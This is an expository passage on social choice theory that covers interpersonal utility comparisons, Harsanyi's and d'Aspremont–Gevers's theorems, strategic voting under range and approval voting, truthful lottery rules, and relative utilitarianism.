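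If only utility levels can be compared between people, any change that keeps all four numbers in the same order preserves the meaningful information. Replacing Bob's 9 with 6 is such a change, provided the same conversion applies to everyone. The Rawlsian rule still favours y, but the sum switches to y, by 8 to 7, so adding utilities requires comparable units.

The table lists the main assumptions. It applies when there are at least three options and Arrow's other conditions hold in their utility versions. The formulas for stretching and shifting match those in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control.

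| What people's utilities have in common | Changes the rule must ignore | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and only each person's order has meaning | Any increasing conversion, different for each person | Dictatorial rules |
| Nothing, though each person's own gaps have meaning | uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Dictatorial rules |
| Levels | One increasing conversion, the same for everyone | Rules that look at a fixed position, such as the worst-off or the median person |
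| Units | uᵢ becomes auᵢ + bᵢ | Sums, with or without weights |
| Levels and units (full comparability) | uᵢ becomes auᵢ + b | All of the above, and mixtures such as the average plus the lowest utility |

The second row has much more information about each person than the first but allows no new rules. The fourth row differs from the second only in replacing each person's own aᵢ with a common a, which makes it possible to add people's utilities.

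### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 defence of adding utilities, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts with Arrow's position, rests on a theorem with three assumptions. Every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the group's preferences do as well, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

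W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

Each lottery gives a list of utilities, one for each person. If two lotteries give the same list, everyone is indifferent between them. The group must then be indifferent too, so W depends only on the list. Mixing two lotteries in equal parts puts each person's utility halfway between its two values, and the axioms put W halfway as well. A function that always turns halfway points into halfway points is linear, so W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If the group must also prefer any change that some members want and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

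Harsanyi derived the weighted sum of utilities instead of assuming it. But Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that he did not determine the weights. If one person's utilities are multiplied by 10 and that person's weight is divided by 10, the group's ranking stays the same. Equal weights therefore have no meaning until someone sets a common unit, which requires the comparison between people that Arrow rejected.

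Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with Schmeidler and Kalai's impossibility theorem because it applies to one profile of preferences at a time. Brandl and Brandt point out that the weights may change when people's preferences do. Independence links different profiles, so the weights are no longer free to change in this way.

Some critics also doubt that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare at all. The numbers come from choices between gambles, so they reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how much good each outcome does them. Someone who refuses a fair bet may get just as much out of winning as someone who accepts it.

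Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining a person who chooses for society with an equal chance of becoming any member of it, with that member's tastes. Such a person would maximise average utility. Hillinger (2004), in *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting*, thinks this forces empathy into a "narrow mathematical corset" and offers a purely selfish version. In his version, delegates at a constitutional convention choose a voting rule without knowing how they will feel about future issues. Each assumes that any of the N ballots in a later election is equally likely to express their own preferences. If sᵢⱼ is the score on ballot i for option j, the delegate's expected utility from option j is the average (1/N)Σᵢsᵢⱼ. Range voting elects the option with the highest average, so every delegate should choose it.

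The argument assumes that a point is worth the same on every ballot the delegate might cast. A delegate who might turn out to be either a desperate voter or a bored one, both scoring 9 and 0, would want the desperate voter's ballot to count for more. Hillinger assumes that members of a society have similar tastes and values, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

### The conditions that single out the sum

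In 1977 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed exactly which conditions lead to the unweighted sum. As Hillinger lists them, the rule must:

- work for every profile of utilities;
- satisfy independence;
- rank x above y if everyone has a higher utility for x;
- ignore who holds which utilities;
- ignore any change from uᵢ to auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for everybody.

A rule meets these conditions only if it ranks options by total utility.

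The proof starts with a result now called welfarism, which Hammond credits in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (1996) to d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) and to Sen (1977). Hall, Zhang and colleagues present a version in *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) in which unanimity, independence and continuity together imply that the collective ranking depends only on each option's list of utilities, so two options with identical lists must tie.

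An example with two people is enough to show the rest. Suppose that x gives them (7, 2) and y gives them (4, 5), for a total of 9 each. Separate shifts make no difference, so we can subtract 4 from both of the first person's utilities and 2 from both of the second's. The lists become (3, 0) and (0, 3), which differ only in who holds which utility. The rule ignores that difference, so x and y tie. The same steps show that any two lists with equal totals tie. Now suppose that x gives (8, 2) instead, for a total of 10. The list (7.5, 1.5) has a total of 9, so it ties with y. Both people do better under (8, 2) than under (7.5, 1.5), so x wins.

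Hillinger applies this result to ballots. He keeps the first four conditions but replaces the last with the requirement that all voters use one scale, whose numbers officials may relabel only for everybody at once. He calls this assumption stronger and says that range voting follows. But it restricts rules less, because there are fewer changes a rule must ignore. Rules that rank candidates by their median or lowest score also meet the conditions, since the result doesn't change when every voter's scale shifts together, and a candidate who scores higher with every voter still wins. To single out the sum, Hillinger needs the original condition that the result doesn't change when one voter adds a point to every candidate, which range voting satisfies and a median rule doesn't. Elsewhere in the paper he simply assumes that the outcome depends on sums, which avoids the problem but gives up the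 derivation.

### Deriving a common unit

Sen, d'Aspremont and Gevers assumed that utilities can be compared between people and worked out what follows. Later economists criticised their approach for not explaining when this assumption is justified. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines proposed an answer that starts from people's rankings of social states.

In a textbook case, everyone's utility is the amount they have of one good plus some function of the rest. Giving someone t more units of that good then raises their utility by t. The good serves as an outside measure, so a utility difference of t has the same interpretation for each person. If a reform is worth 30 units of the good to Ann and leaves Bob worse off by the equivalent of 20 units, it raises the sum of their utilities by 10.

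Caradonna and Raines extend the idea from a physical good to any systematic way of transforming one social state into another. A transformation is a unit for a person if applying t steps of it raises their utility by exactly t, wherever they start. Utilities are comparable when the same transformation is a unit for everyone. They then prove that a planner who respects such a unit, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's axioms, must add up utilities. Under this definition, one can test for unit comparability, which earlier writers had assumed.

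However, the theory can allow several units for the same preferences, and these can lead to different sums and collective rankings. For preferences over lotteries, Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's gains over a reference point, are all sums of comparable utilities in different units. When preferences vary enough, every valid sum is one of these three or a simple combination of them. Choosing among them takes an economic or ethical judgment. Caradonna and Raines also say that their units do not measure what people feel.

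None of this supplies a unit for a score ballot. The theory requires a continuous space of social states, such as allocations of goods, in which one can always move a little further in the same direction, but an election has only a short list of candidates and no quantity that voters could add to each of them.

### What a shared ballot scale means

One reading of range voting's shared scale is that it compares voters' utilities. Another is that it only gives voters equal power.

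Arrow's objection to adding utilities, each of which he called "a psychic magnitude in his mind", applies to the first reading. Even if psychologists could measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, nobody could say how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh another person's opposite preference. Printing the same numbers on every ballot does not solve this, because each voter decides privately which number matches a feeling.

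Hillinger defends both readings. He argues that a shared scale with fixed ends gives all voters the same power over the result. He adds that if a ballot score can stand for the voter's cardinal utility, which is a separate condition, the range winner is by definition the utilitarian choice. He accepts that voting theory cannot control what lies behind a ballot, and thinks it should not judge people's preferences. In his view, the scores are the relevant utilities because they are what voters chose to report.

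He also argues that Arrow's theory cannot apply to any real election, since every method except unanimity adds up numbers. This claim is too strong, because the Borda count adds up points but derives them from rankings alone.

Smith's position is nearer to the second reading. He takes the meaning of a score to be its effect on who wins, which is exact and the same for every voter, even if two voters mean different things by a 6. He thinks the ideal method for perfectly honest beings would have each voter report utilities in agreed units, but that humans cannot use it because they have no such units. He recommends range voting, which limits the scores, as a workable substitute.

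The two readings can lead to different conclusions even in a simple election. Suppose that electing x instead of y would lower one voter's utility by 100 units, on some scale valid for everyone, and raise two other voters' utility by 10 units each. If all three use the whole ballot scale, x wins by 18 points to 9. On the equal-power reading, nothing is wrong with this result, because each voter could move it by nine points and two outvoted one. Yet total utility would have been 80 units higher with y. For y to win, the two voters with less at stake would have to hold back, for example by scoring x only one point above y. Hillinger concedes that this won't happen with two candidates, because voters have too strong an incentive to use the full range.

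If voters always stretch their opinions to fill the scale, changing the units of anyone's utility does not change the ballots. The procedure from utilities to winner then compares neither levels nor units between people, so by Sen's theorem it must break one of Arrow's conditions. It breaks independence, as Arrow's 1951 example with z removed illustrates. If voters instead score against a fixed standard, the procedure satisfies independence, but a voter who feels everything more intensely has more influence, and someone has to justify treating those intensities as comparable.

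Chichilnisky remarked that even equal power, which gives everyone the same minimum and maximum, can count as a weak form of comparison between people, since it makes one person's whole range equal to another's. A group may adopt that equality because it is fair, as with one person, one vote, without believing that people's ranges are actually equal.

Verbal labels on the scale help only if voters apply them in roughly the same way. One voter may call a candidate "good" for being honest, while another reserves the word for the best politician of a generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2016 result by Morreau that parallels the stretching proof. If voters may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, graded ballots contain no more information than the rankings behind them, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

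## How strategic voters use scores, from 1973

Even honest voters can mean different things by the same grade, and strategic voters choose a score for its effect on the result, whatever it is supposed to mean. For example, someone who likes B almost as much as A may still give B a 0 to help A win. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every voting rule is open to strategic voting unless it leaves something to chance, lets one voter dictate the result, or has at most two possible winners.

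### The manipulation theorems

The better-known theorem concerns ranked ballots, and Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three candidates can win. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or in some election a voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

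The earlier Borda example with four candidates is a case of this. The voter with the order ABCD could make A overtake B by moving B from second place to last. If that voter still likes B second best, the new ranking is false but gives the voter a better result.

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) derives this theorem about rankings from a broader result that, unlike Arrow's theorem, also applies to range voting. The result is about game forms, procedures in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. Filling in a score ballot is such an action, just as ranking is. An action is dominant for a person if, whatever everyone else does, no other action would serve that person better. A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant action whatever their preferences are.

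Vlek writes in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the proof, that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that someone has, for each outcome, an action that guarantees it. Range voting with three candidates has three possible outcomes and, with several voters, no dictator, so it cannot be straightforward.

Suppose a voter has utilities of 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, and scores candidates from 0 to 9. If the other voters' totals are 50 for A, 55 for B and 20 for C, the voter can make A win by giving A 9 and B no more than 3. If the other totals are 20 for A, 50 for B and 55 for C, A cannot win, and the voter can stop C only by giving B at least 6. No score for B works in both cases. The natural honest ballot of 9, 7, 0 elects B in the first case, and 9, 0, 0 elects C in the second.

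Gibbard's broader result holds no matter which score ballot counts as honest, a question with no clear answer when voters choose their own standards. It implies that even a voter willing to misreport must guess how others will vote.

### The best score in a large election

In a large election, strategic voters guess which candidates might tie for first, because one ballot changes the result only when the top two are almost level. Economists Roger Myerson and Robert Weber published a model of this in 1993, and Smith uses their formula in his 2000 paper.

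Let bᵢ be the score a voter gives candidate i, and uᵢ the voter's utility if i wins. If j is ahead of i by fewer than bᵢ − bⱼ points before the voter arrives, the ballot changes the winner from j to i. With many voters, a gap of three points is about as likely as a gap of four or five. The chance of changing the winner is therefore about pᵢⱼ(bᵢ − bⱼ), where pᵢⱼ is the chance that i and j are in contention at any particular small gap. The change is worth uᵢ − uⱼ to the voter. Adding up all pairs of candidates gives the expected gain from the ballot:

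G = Σ pᵢⱼ (bᵢ − bⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)

Collecting the terms that contain bᵢ turns this into G = Σ kᵢbᵢ, where

kᵢ = Σ pᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ), summed over every rival j.

Since one voter among many can't noticeably alter the tie probabilities, kᵢ doesn't depend on the ballot, and the gain from candidate i's score is a straight line with slope kᵢ. The best score is the maximum if kᵢ is positive and the minimum if it is negative. A score in between is as good as the extremes only if kᵢ is zero.

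For the voter with utilities 1, 0.8 and 0, A's slope is always positive and C's is always negative. B's slope is 0.8 × p(BC) − 0.2 × p(AB), so the voter should give B the maximum score if a tie between B and C is more than a quarter as likely as a tie between A and B. The table shows two cases, with tie probabilities and gains in millionths.

| | All ties equally likely | A and B well ahead |
|---|---|---|
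| p(AB), p(AC), p(BC) | 2, 2, 2 | 10, 1, 1 |
| Slopes for A, B, C | 2.4, 1.2, −3.6 | 3.0, −1.2, −1.8 |
| Best ballot | 9, 9, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |
| Gain from the best ballot | 32.4 | 27.0 |
| Gain from 9, 7, 0 | 30.0 | 18.6 |

The voter's opinion of B is the same in both columns, but B's best score goes from 9 to 0 because the race has changed. A coarser scale would not prevent this, since the best score on a scale from 0 to 3 is still 0 or 3. Smith shows that if all ties are equally likely, as in the first column, the voter should give the maximum to every candidate who is better than the average of the list. The average here is 0.6, and B is above it.

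However, strategic voters gain very little. In the first column, an honest voter gives up 2.4 millionths of the difference between the best and worst result. Smith calculates that if a million voters choose between two candidates by tossing fair coins, one more vote has about a 1 in 1,671 chance of mattering. If the coins favour one side by 51 to 49, the chance is about 10⁻⁹⁰. He concludes that voting at all is usually irrational, and concedes that this could be a reason not to take the analysis of rational voters too seriously. Even a slight wish to be honest would outweigh gains this small. But Smith points to the dominance of two parties in the United States as evidence that many voters do avoid wasting a vote under plurality, where the individual gain is just as small. Trials are needed to find out how many voters exaggerate on score ballots.

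### From range voting to approval voting

If every voter follows the formula, all ballots contain only top and bottom scores, and range voting becomes approval voting. With five candidates and a scale from 0 to 9, a ballot can then carry at most 5 bits of information, down from 16.6. The scores also change meaning, showing which candidates lie above a threshold that each voter set by looking at the polls.

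In *Preference Intensity Representation* (2014), Núñez and Laslier proved a more exact version of this claim. They compared equilibria, in which every voter's ballot is a best reply to the tie probabilities that all the ballots together produce. An intermediate ballot is an average of extreme ones. For example, three ballots of 9, 6, 0 add up to the same totals as two of 9, 9, 0 and one of 9, 0, 0. A strategic voter casts 9, 6, 0 only when B's slope is zero, and then either extreme ballot would serve that voter equally well. So for any equilibrium with intermediate ballots, there is another with only extreme ballots and the same expected totals and likely winners. Range voting with any number of levels is therefore strategically equivalent to approval voting in large elections.

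The same argument applies to cumulative voting, in which each voter has a fixed stock of points to divide among the candidates. A strategic voter puts the whole stock on one candidate, so the rule is equivalent to plurality. Extending a ballot changes the outcome of strategic voting only if it adds new extremes. Moving from plurality to approval does this, because a voter can now fully support two candidates at once, but moving from approval to range voting adds only intermediate scores.

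Smith accepts that strategic voters give extreme scores but argues that range voting still gets more information from them than other additive rules do. He compares what voters can still express after doing as much as possible to help their preferred frontrunner beat the other. Under plurality they can express nothing more, because their single vote has gone to that frontrunner. Under a rule that limited the sum of the squares of a voter's scores, they would use almost all of that limit on the two frontrunners and reveal very little about anyone else. In range voting, they can give one frontrunner 9 and the other 0 and still score every other candidate however they like. Approval voting has the same advantage, so this argument doesn't justify allowing scores between 0 and 9.

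### Voting by the polls

To use the formula, a voter needs to know which ties are likely. Smith assumes that a poll has ranked the candidates and that a candidate is equally likely to tie with each of those ahead. The voter gives the maximum score to the frontrunner they prefer and the minimum to the other. They then go down the poll, giving each remaining candidate the maximum if that candidate is better than the average of those already considered, and the minimum otherwise.

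Suppose a voter's utilities for five candidates, in poll order, are 3, 9, 1, 5 and 0. The strategic range ballot gives the second and fourth candidates the top score and the rest the bottom score. Under Borda's method, the same strategy gives the candidates 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2 points, so the voter's least-liked candidate gets 2 points and the third favourite gets none. The Borda ballot therefore reverses the voter's preferences among the bottom three, instead of just omitting them as the range ballot does.

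Range ballots can also contain reversals, but only with at least four candidates. If a voter's utilities are 10, 9, 0 and 8 in poll order, Smith's method gives the second candidate the minimum score because the contest with the first matters most. The fourth candidate's 8 exceeds the average of the first three, 6.3, and gets the maximum. The fourth candidate therefore scores higher than the second, whom the voter prefers.

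Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, derived a simpler rule, under which reversals never occur. He assumed that officials fail to record each vote with some small probability, a mistake he linked to the disputed Florida count of 2000. In his model, by far the most likely tie is between the expected leader and the runner-up, and every other candidate is much more likely to tie with the leader than with anyone else. The voter should therefore approve everyone they prefer to the leader, and approve the leader only if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. In the example with 10, 9, 0 and 8, the voter approves only the first candidate. Laslier later published the argument as *The Leader Rule* (2009).

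Under this rule, if the polls match the votes, the leader is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate one to one. The leader's approvals come from the voters who prefer the leader to the runner-up, and each other candidate's approvals come from the voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. Since the leader is ahead of the runner-up, a majority prefers the leader to the runner-up. The remaining candidates have fewer approvals than the runner-up, so even fewer voters prefer them to the leader. Laslier proved that if a Condorcet winner exists, strategic approval voting elects that candidate. The same holds for range voting, because strategic range voters cast approval ballots.

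A variant of the earlier election in which sincere range voting passes over the Condorcet winner shows what changes.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **469** | **849** | **235** |

B wins easily if everyone is sincere, although voters prefer A to B by 51 to 49 and A to C by 53 to 47. Suppose a poll shows B leading and A second. Under Laslier's rule the 51 approve only A and the other 49 approve only B, so A takes the lead. In the next poll, with A leading and B second, the 47 who prefer C to A also approve C. A now has 51 approvals, B 49 and C 47, and nobody has a reason to change their ballot. The 51 prefer A only mildly, but that no longer affects the result, so range voting elects the majority's choice, A, instead of the utilitarian winner, B.

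Smith has since claimed a similar result for a simpler strategy, in which voters give the maximum to the frontrunner they prefer, give the minimum to the other, and score the rest as they please. He says a Condorcet winner who is one of the two frontrunners will then always win, but a third candidate with high enough scores can still beat both. Suppose 51 voters rank X, Z, Y and 49 rank Y, Z, X, with X and Y as frontrunners. X is the Condorcet winner, but if everyone gives Z a 6 on a 0-to-9 scale, Z wins with 600 points to 459 for X. The strategy does ensure that X beats Y, but stopping Z from winning takes something like Laslier's rule, under which nobody approves Z without preferring Z to the leader.

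Laslier's result also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In his model, recording errors affect each candidate's total separately. But when turnout is uncertain, more voters than expected may approve both A and B, which raises both totals and leaves the gap between them unchanged. *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* applies Myerson's Poisson games, in which the number of voters is random, and gives an example where more than half of the voters rank a candidate first and another candidate wins in equilibrium. So strategic voters will often elect a Condorcet winner under range voting, but no theorem guarantees it for every plausible kind of uncertainty.

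### When a middle score is best

The formula assumes that each extra point is as likely to matter as the last. This can fail in a small group. Suppose a voter who can give each candidate a score from 0 to 10 gets $1,000 if A wins, gets nothing if B wins, and loses $1,000 if C wins. The other voters' totals for A, B and C are equally likely to be (92, 93, 90) or (88, 92, 99).

| Ballot | Result in the first case | Result in the second case | Average |
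|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | A wins, 102 to 93 | C wins, 99 to 98 | $0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | B wins, 103 to 102 | B wins, 102 to 99 | $0 |
| 10, 8, 0 | A wins, 102 to 101 | B wins, 100 to 99 | $500 |

In the second case B needs at least 8 points from this voter to beat C. In the first case B must get no more than 8, or A no longer wins. The first seven points for B change nothing, the eighth is valuable and the tenth is harmful, so the voter's gain does not rise in a straight line with B's score. The gain changes in steps because the voter knows the possible totals almost exactly. If each total could vary by hundreds of points, as in a public election, the steps would smooth out into a straight line.

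Núñez and Laslier found that a middle score can also be best in an equilibrium. In their example, seven voters score three candidates from 0 to 2. One voter is indifferent between several ballots and picks one at random, so the others don't know how that voter will vote. Two voters have utilities of 0, 6 and 1 for the three candidates. For each of them, the ballot 0, 2, 1 has an expected utility of 10/9, compared with 1 for either 0, 2, 0 or 0, 2, 2. The middle score makes the third candidate strong enough to tie with the first but too weak to win outright. Range voting in a committee therefore isn't always equivalent to approval voting, though these voters use the middle score tactically and not to show how much they like the third candidate.

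### Unequal use of the scale

The result is worse if only some voters exaggerate. Suppose 60 voters honestly score A 10 and B 6, while 40 exaggerate and score A 0 and B 10. A gets 600 points and B gets 360 + 400 = 760, so B wins although 60 of the 100 voters prefer A.

This might be the result range voting is meant to produce, if the 60 care little and the 40 care a lot. But the same ballots could also come from 100 people whose preferences are equally strong, if 60 report them accurately and 40 exaggerate. If the 40 had also used 10 and 6, A would have won by 840 to 760.

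The 60 can protect themselves by giving B lower scores. If 27 of them lower B from 6 to 0, B drops to 598 and A wins. A also wins if all 60 give B a 3 or less. Any majority that agrees on a favourite can force a win by giving it the maximum and every other candidate the minimum. But to protect themselves this way, voters must know that sincere scoring could lose them the election. Under range voting, influence therefore depends partly on who understands the tactics. This undermines the claim that a common scale gives everyone equal power, because some voters use less of the power available to them all.

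James Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* estimates how often voters could benefit from voting insincerely under eight rules. He simulated elections in three ways and checked whether any group of voters could gain by jointly abandoning sincere ballots. Range voting, approval voting, Borda's method and the Coombs rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, were the most vulnerable. The Hare rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, was the least vulnerable. These results don't measure whether voters would find a manipulation or how much harm it would do, and a rule that is easy to manipulate can still elect a good candidate after voters manipulate it.

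### Lehtinen's case for strategic voting

Lehtinen goes further and argues that strategic voting is usually beneficial. In his models, strategic voters elect the utilitarian winner more often than sincere voters do, under every commonly used rule he had studied. His explanation is that a candidate with broad support picks up strategic votes from people whose favourites can't win, while one with passionate supporters and many enemies does not.

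In an example plurality election, 40 voters have utilities of 10 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C. Another 35 have 10 for C, 7 for B and 0 for A, and 25 have 10 for B, 5 for A and 0 for C. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins with 40 votes, though B has the highest total utility, 775 to A's 525. Ignoring ties between B and C, the 35 supporters of C do better by voting for B if 7 × p(AB) is greater than 10 × p(AC), which means an A–B tie must be more than about 1.4 times as likely as an A–C tie. If they switch, B wins by 60 to 40. If they valued B at 1 instead of 7, an A–B tie would have to be more than ten times as likely, so the strength of their preferences affects the result even though the ballot doesn't record it.

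Lehtinen therefore distinguishes the rule that counts ballots from the whole process that leads from utilities and beliefs to a winner. Even when ballots record only a first choice, that process may respond to how strongly voters hold their preferences. To compare such processes, he applies the same set of utilities to every rule, so that his assumptions about how one person's utility compares with another's favour no rule in advance.

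This argument helps plurality and ranking rules more than range voting. If voters report their utilities exactly, range voting always elects the utilitarian winner, so strategy cannot improve the result. In the 100-voter example above, strategic range voting replaced B with a candidate who had barely half as many sincere points. Lehtinen himself calls range voting "highly manipulable" and says that very few social choice theorists would trust it to find the utilitarian winner. If he is right about the other rules, collecting less information hurts them less than it seems to, because strategic voting restores some of the missing information.

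### What honest ballots cost

Gibbard's 1973 theorem does not cover rules that use chance. *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (Zeckhauser, 1973) describes a lottery in which voters do best by voting honestly. Each voter writes down one name, one ballot is drawn at random, and the name on it wins. A ballot matters only if it is the one drawn, so voters have no reason to name anyone but their favourite.

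Under the draw, however, compromises lose. Suppose half the voters have utilities of 1 for X, 0.9 for Z and 0 for Y, and the other half have 1 for Y, 0.9 for Z and 0 for X. The draw gives every voter an expected utility of 0.5, while Z would have given everyone 0.9. Zeckhauser concluded that such inefficiency comes from the structure of schemes that elicit true preferences.

A lottery can also elicit an honest score. It draws one voter, who reports a number s between 0 and 1 for the middle of three candidates. It then elects this voter's favourite with probability (4 − s²)/6, the middle candidate with probability (1 + 2s)/6, and the least-liked with probability (1 − s)²/6. If the middle candidate's true utility is u, the voter's expected utility is (4 − s² + u + 2us)/6, which is highest when s = u. For a voter with u = 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives about 0.907, against 0.9 for reporting 1 and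 0.8 for reporting 0. Raising s increases the middle candidate's chance at a steady rate but reduces the favourite's at an increasing rate, so beyond s = u the voter loses more than they gain.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, asked how close such truthful rules can come to the result of range voting with honest ballots. They rescaled each voter's utilities and measured a rule by the average share of the best possible total that its lottery secures in the worst election for that rule. They proved that no truthful rule can guarantee 94 per cent of that total, and obtained tighter bounds for three candidates and many voters.

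| Truthful rule | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| A candidate drawn at random | 0.333 |
| The favourite of a random voter | About 0.5 |
| A majority vote between two random candidates | About 0.5 |
| The best rule that uses only rankings | Between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| The best rule that consults one random voter and may use scores | More than 0.660 |

Scores therefore help even when the rule must keep voters honest, since the last rule beats every rule based on rankings. The gain is modest, and the rule achieves it by mixing a quadratic lottery of the kind just described with the favourite of a random voter. The guarantees weaken sharply as the number of candidates grows. The best truthful rule that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found for m candidates secures at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the best total, which beats the 1/m from a random draw only when there are more than about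 53 candidates. They also proved that no truthful rule using only rankings can do better than the order of m^(−2/3). These are worst cases, and an ordinary election might go much better, but few electorates would accept filling a public office by consulting one random voter.

Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, set a weaker requirement, that honesty be each voter's best choice when everyone else is honest and nobody knows the others' actual preferences. He assumed that voters' preferences are independent of each other and that no candidate is favored in advance. Under these conditions he constructed a rule using strength of preference that yields more total utility on average than any rule based on rankings.

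With three candidates, Kim's voters choose between two ballots, (1, A, 0) and (1, B, 0), where A is a lower score for the middle candidate and B a higher one. If voters' utilities for the middle candidate are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two scores could be 0.25 and 0.75. Since all ties are equally likely, the higher score is better for the voter exactly when their utility for the middle candidate is above 0.5, so they can honestly report which half it falls in. With a full scale, the same voter would be tempted to give a 0 or 1, so leaving scores off the ballot makes the remaining ones more informative.

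Kim's result requires that voters regard all the candidates as equally likely to win, and published polls usually give them reason to think otherwise. The voter with utilities 1, 0.8 and 0 would give B the higher score when all ties are equally likely, but the lower one once A and B are well ahead. Kim notes that Majumdar and Sen showed in 2004 that the only ranking rules under which voters are honest are dictatorial, in a setting where the candidates do not start out equally likely to win and preferences are unrestricted.

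## Rescaled utilities and weaker independence, from 1999

Suppose voters are honest except that they always rescale their scores to fill the whole scale. Range voting then becomes relative utilitarianism. If Mᵢ and mᵢ are person i's highest and lowest utilities on the current list, the rule ranks each option x by

W(x) = Σ (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ),

and leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all the options. The rule needs no comparison of utilities between people, but it breaks independence. In 1999 Dhillon and Mertens found a weaker form of independence that it does satisfy. They proved that no other rule satisfies this form together with weakened versions of Arrow's other conditions.

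### Redundant options

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, uses an example with two people and three options to explain why Arrow's independence condition may be too strong. The first person has utilities of 1, 0 and α for f, g and h, and the second has 0, 1 and α. For any α between 0 and 1, the first person ranks them f, h, g and the second ranks them g, h, f, so independence requires the same group ranking for every α. Relative utilitarianism gives f and g a total of 1 each and h a total of 2α, so h comes last if α is 0.4 and first if α is 0.6. It seems reasonable for the group ranking to depend on α, since h gives both people nearly their maximum utility when α is 0.9.

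Dhillon and Mertens's replacement condition applies only to redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is as good for everybody. Here h is redundant only when α is 0.5, because both people then value it like a fair coin toss between f and g. At 0.6 the first person would need a 60 per cent chance of f and the second a 40 per cent chance, so no single lottery is as good as h for both. If people change their minds only about redundant options, and those options remain redundant, the condition requires the group's ranking of the other options to stay the same. Relative utilitarianism meets the condition because the utility of a lottery lies between those of its outcomes, so a redundant option never sets the top or bottom of anyone's scale.

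Harsanyi's theorem already makes the group's utility a weighted sum, but the weights can vary with people's preferences. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, explain how further axioms fix them. Suppose a planner moves 1 per cent of probability from Ann's worst option to her best. How much must the planner move from Bob's best option to his worst to end up indifferent, if the changes affect nobody else? Under relative utilitarianism the answer is always 1 per cent, and three axioms lead to it:

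- Separability: the answer depends only on Ann's and Bob's preferences, so the planner can't give Bob extra weight because few others agree with him.
- Invariance: the answer stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. With enough options, this makes each person's weight constant, so the planner can't give Bob less weight for having bad taste.
- Anonymity: the rule treats everyone alike, so the weights are equal.

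Dhillon's *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995) started from the axiom that if society divides into two groups and both prefer one lottery to another, society must prefer it too. Börgers and Choo report errors in the published version of this theorem and its proof, and did not know whether they could be repaired. Dhillon and Mertens instead used a weak monotonicity axiom and a continuity axiom. Their continuity axiom is intricate because Chichilnisky's theorem rules out the simple kind. Without the continuity axiom, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences.

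Dhillon notes that the derivation starts with no comparability between people and ends with full comparability. She traces this mainly to anonymity, which rules out different scales for different people. The axioms therefore imply only that a rule which treats people alike must count everyone's best and worst options as equally far apart, not that people feel them to be. Comparability can also enter through other axioms. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive relative utilitarianism from an impartiality axiom about two people with opposed preferences of "equal strength", so the result depends on how they define equal strength.

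These proofs also need many options. Börgers and Choo assume more than six times as many options as people, which would mean over 600 options for 100 voters, far more than on a ballot with five names. They consider the assumption reasonable for policy, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States.

### Options that are possible but not available

Arrow's independence condition does not cover what happens when an option leaves the list. Peitler and Schlag, in a 2024 paper posted to a public preprint archive in September 2026, treat this as a separate assumption, which they call menu independence. Their "menu" is the set of options the group can choose now, out of a larger set of possible options. Independence requires the ranking of the menu to ignore people's opinions about options off the menu, while menu independence requires the ranking of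 the remaining options to stay the same when one leaves. Peitler and Schlag credit Sen with pointing out in 1993 that Arrow had assumed menu independence without saying so.

Peitler and Schlag argue that both conditions discard useful information. They use an example from Pearce to argue against independence. Five children face a choice between x, which gives four of them 1,001 toys but lets the fifth die of an illness, and y, which gives those four 1,000 toys and cures the fifth. Four of the five prefer x. Peitler and Schlag add four options that are possible but not available. In each, a different one of the other four children dies and everyone else has 1,001 toys. Suppose that having one toy fewer lowers a child's utility by a thousandth of the gap between the best outcome and death. Then x wins by 4 to 1 if we rescale utilities over x and y alone, but y wins by about 5 to 4 if we rescale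 over all six options.

They argue against menu independence by citing Sen's example of a polite guest, who may leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two.

Their weaker conditions apply only to comparable options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person likes it exactly as much as some lottery over that set. In other words, nobody thinks it is better than the best of the others or worse than the worst. The lottery can differ from person to person, so more options are comparable than redundant. In Brandl's example, h is comparable to f and g for every α.

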